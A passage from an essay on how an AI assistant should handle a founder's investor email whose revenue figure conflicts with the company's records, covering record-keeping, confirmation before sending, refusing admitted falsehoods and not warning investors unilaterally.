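This duty also transfers worst. A lawyer who considers warning a bank has usually seen much of the evidence, can take advice from another lawyer, and must answer to a court or disciplinary body afterwards. The assistant has a folder that may be incomplete and nobody to consult. In the invented example above, warning outsiders after every alarm would cast suspicion on 49,500 honest people to catch 9,000 false claims. Asking the user first would remove many false alarms, but some honest founders would answer badly or not at all. A faulty update could also make the assistant send thousands of groundless warnings before anybody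 noticed, and investors would not easily forget reading that a company's revenue may be false.

Privacy is another reason for an assistant not to contact a user's investors. If people thought their assistant might do so, many would stop giving it their accounts. It would then have nothing to compare the email with, and the duty to read would serve no purpose.

An assistant that finds an error should therefore tell the user, offer to draft a correction, and stop repeating the claim, but it should not warn outsiders on its own initiative. If an investor asks whether the figure is right, the assistant should pass the question to the founder and not confirm the figure. The case for telling outsiders directly is strongest when the assistant caused the error by dropping a condition from an email that it then sent unsupervised, because the founder never authorised the stronger claim. Even then,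 the founder should normally approve the correction, but a company could give its assistant permission in advance to correct its own wording.

Developers can do some of the gatekeeping that an assistant shouldn't. AI Snake Oil's essay argues that reviewing an account's history is far easier than judging one request at a time, because an analyst can draw on hundreds of messages. A developer could suspend an account that had sent false figures to fifty lenders. Finding such accounts requires looking at users' messages, so the developer needs to publish its rules and give users a way to appeal.

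### Keeping a record

Tax preparers who claim certain credits for clients must record their questions and the client's answers. An AI assistant can keep such a record with less effort than a person can. The record is also more necessary for an assistant, because people can't question it later under oath about what it noticed.

The record protects honest users as well as investors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a verifiable record of what an AI agent did in a customer's name protects the customer against the organisation the agent dealt with. A founder accused of inventing the $2.4 million could use the record to show that the assistant raised the conflict and the founder explained it. Enyo Law expects logs to matter in disputes over AI, and advises lawyers to consider early whether such evidence exists and how to preserve it.

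The duty to keep a record should carry over to AI assistants, but within limits, because a full transcript of everything a founder typed while tired and worried about money is also evidence that an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain. The record should be short, with the claim, its source, any material conflict, the question, the answer, the final text and who approved it. The user should be able to see it. The record of a sent message should be kept for as long as the message is. A draft that nobody sends hardly needs a record.

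### Drafting and sending

A draft gives the founder a chance to catch an error before the investors see it. If a material conflict is unresolved, the assistant can note it beside the draft and leave the decision to the founder. When the assistant sends messages unsupervised, nobody else will catch the error, so it should hold the message until the conflict is resolved.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder lets several AI agents work without oversight. One of them forecasts customer and revenue growth and prepares the pitch to investors. Kolt asks whether its glowing forecasts amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. The answer may depend on facts that no person looked at, since the founder saw the forecasts but not the assumptions behind them.

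*Acting with AI* proposes a confirmation step in which the agent describes a high-risk act, including one that affects third parties, and the user approves it before the agent goes ahead. It also raises the question of whether such steps cover the publication of factual claims. According to the paper, a single permission at set-up does little once an agent has been acting for some time. A user may knowingly choose to let the agent act alone, and the log should then show that choice. But a founder who switched on automatic sending in January has not approved a revenue figure the assistant wrote in June.

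Asking the user to confirm an action only helps if the user can see the problem. A founder who is asked "Send this email to 14 investors?" may simply approve it. The founder has a reason to stop if the assistant adds that the email gives revenue as $2.4 million but the subscriptions sheet shows $1.8 million.

Reviewing AI output may sometimes increase a user's legal risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement suggests that a person who manually reviews AI output before publication is more likely to count as its publisher in a defamation case. Skipping review would still be a poor strategy for a company, because a company that deliberately uses AI to publish statements in the course of its business is also more likely to count as a publisher, and careless users can be liable for negligence.

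### The investor email

The gap between the founder's $2.4 million and the spreadsheet's $1.8 million is clearly material, so the assistant asks the question set out earlier. Its next step depends on the answer.

**The founder explains the conflict.** The founder replies that the sheet leaves out a contract signed on Monday, worth $50,000 a month. That would bring the monthly total to $200,000, which is $2.4 million a year, so the explanation accounts for the whole gap. The assistant need not ask to see the contract. Some companies count only subscriptions that have already started, however, so the email should mention it:

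> Annual recurring revenue is now $2.4 million, including a contract signed on Monday that adds $600,000 a year.

If the founder had said that renewals should bring the total to $2.4 million, the figure would be a forecast, and the email would have to read "Recurring revenue is $1.8 million a year, and we expect it to reach $2.4 million if the renewals come in."

**The founder ignores the conflict.** The founder answers "just send it". A compiling accountant who got this reply would have to withdraw if the accounts would otherwise mislead. The assistant has weaker evidence, because nobody has tested the spreadsheet, and a busy founder may simply be right. It can therefore finish the draft with the founder's figure, but it should not send the email itself:

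> The draft is ready, with revenue at $2.4 million as you asked. I still can't reconcile that with the $1.8 million in the subscriptions sheet, so I haven't sent the draft. You can explain the difference, send the draft yourself, or have me send it without the revenue figure.

The last option is open only if leaving the figure out would not mislead the investors. With the draft in hand, the founder can send a false figure with one click, but they will have seen both numbers and chosen one. Withholding the draft as well would inconvenience every founder with an old spreadsheet without stopping a dishonest one, who could type the sentence unaided.

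**The founder admits that the figure is false.** The founder writes, "It's 1.8, but they need to hear 2.4." The assistant should neither draft nor send the claim. Changing it to "approximately $2.4 million" or "management estimates $2.4 million" would not help, since the investors would still come away with a figure the founder knows is wrong. The assistant can offer to make the best honest case:

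> I can't write that revenue is $2.4 million, because you've told me it's $1.8 million and the investors would rely on the figure. I can write the email with $1.8 million and put your strongest accurate numbers beside it.

Suppose the founder then replies, "Fine, it really is 2.4." OPM's lawyers accepted assurances like that, and the fraud continued. After an admission, the assistant needs a specific explanation before it uses the higher figure, and the explanation must fit the evidence, as a missing contract might. It does not write to the investors about the conversation. The assistant has no good way to prevent the founder from starting a new chat and leaving out the admission.

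**The founder explained the conflict, but the figure proves false after sending.** The assistant sent the email in the morning, relying on the contract signed on Monday. In the afternoon the founder uploads a message from the customer, who has decided not to sign. The assistant did nothing wrong in the morning, but it can no longer repeat the figure. It should tell the founder at once, hold any scheduled follow-up that uses the figure, and offer a correction:

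> This morning's email gave our annual recurring revenue as $2.4 million, which included a contract the customer has not signed. The correct figure is $1.8 million. I apologise for the error.

Most founders would send it, if only because the investors are likely to find out. If this one refuses, the assistant should stop helping with any message that depends on the false figure. If an investor asks whether the $2.4 million is right, the assistant can reply, "I've passed your question to the founder, who will answer it directly."

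In many states the rules might let a lawyer in the same position warn the investors. The assistant should not warn them, even though they may lose money that a warning would have saved. It is more likely than the lawyer to have misread the situation, and founders would stop showing it the documents that revealed the error. It should stay silent so that it can catch more errors before they are sent.
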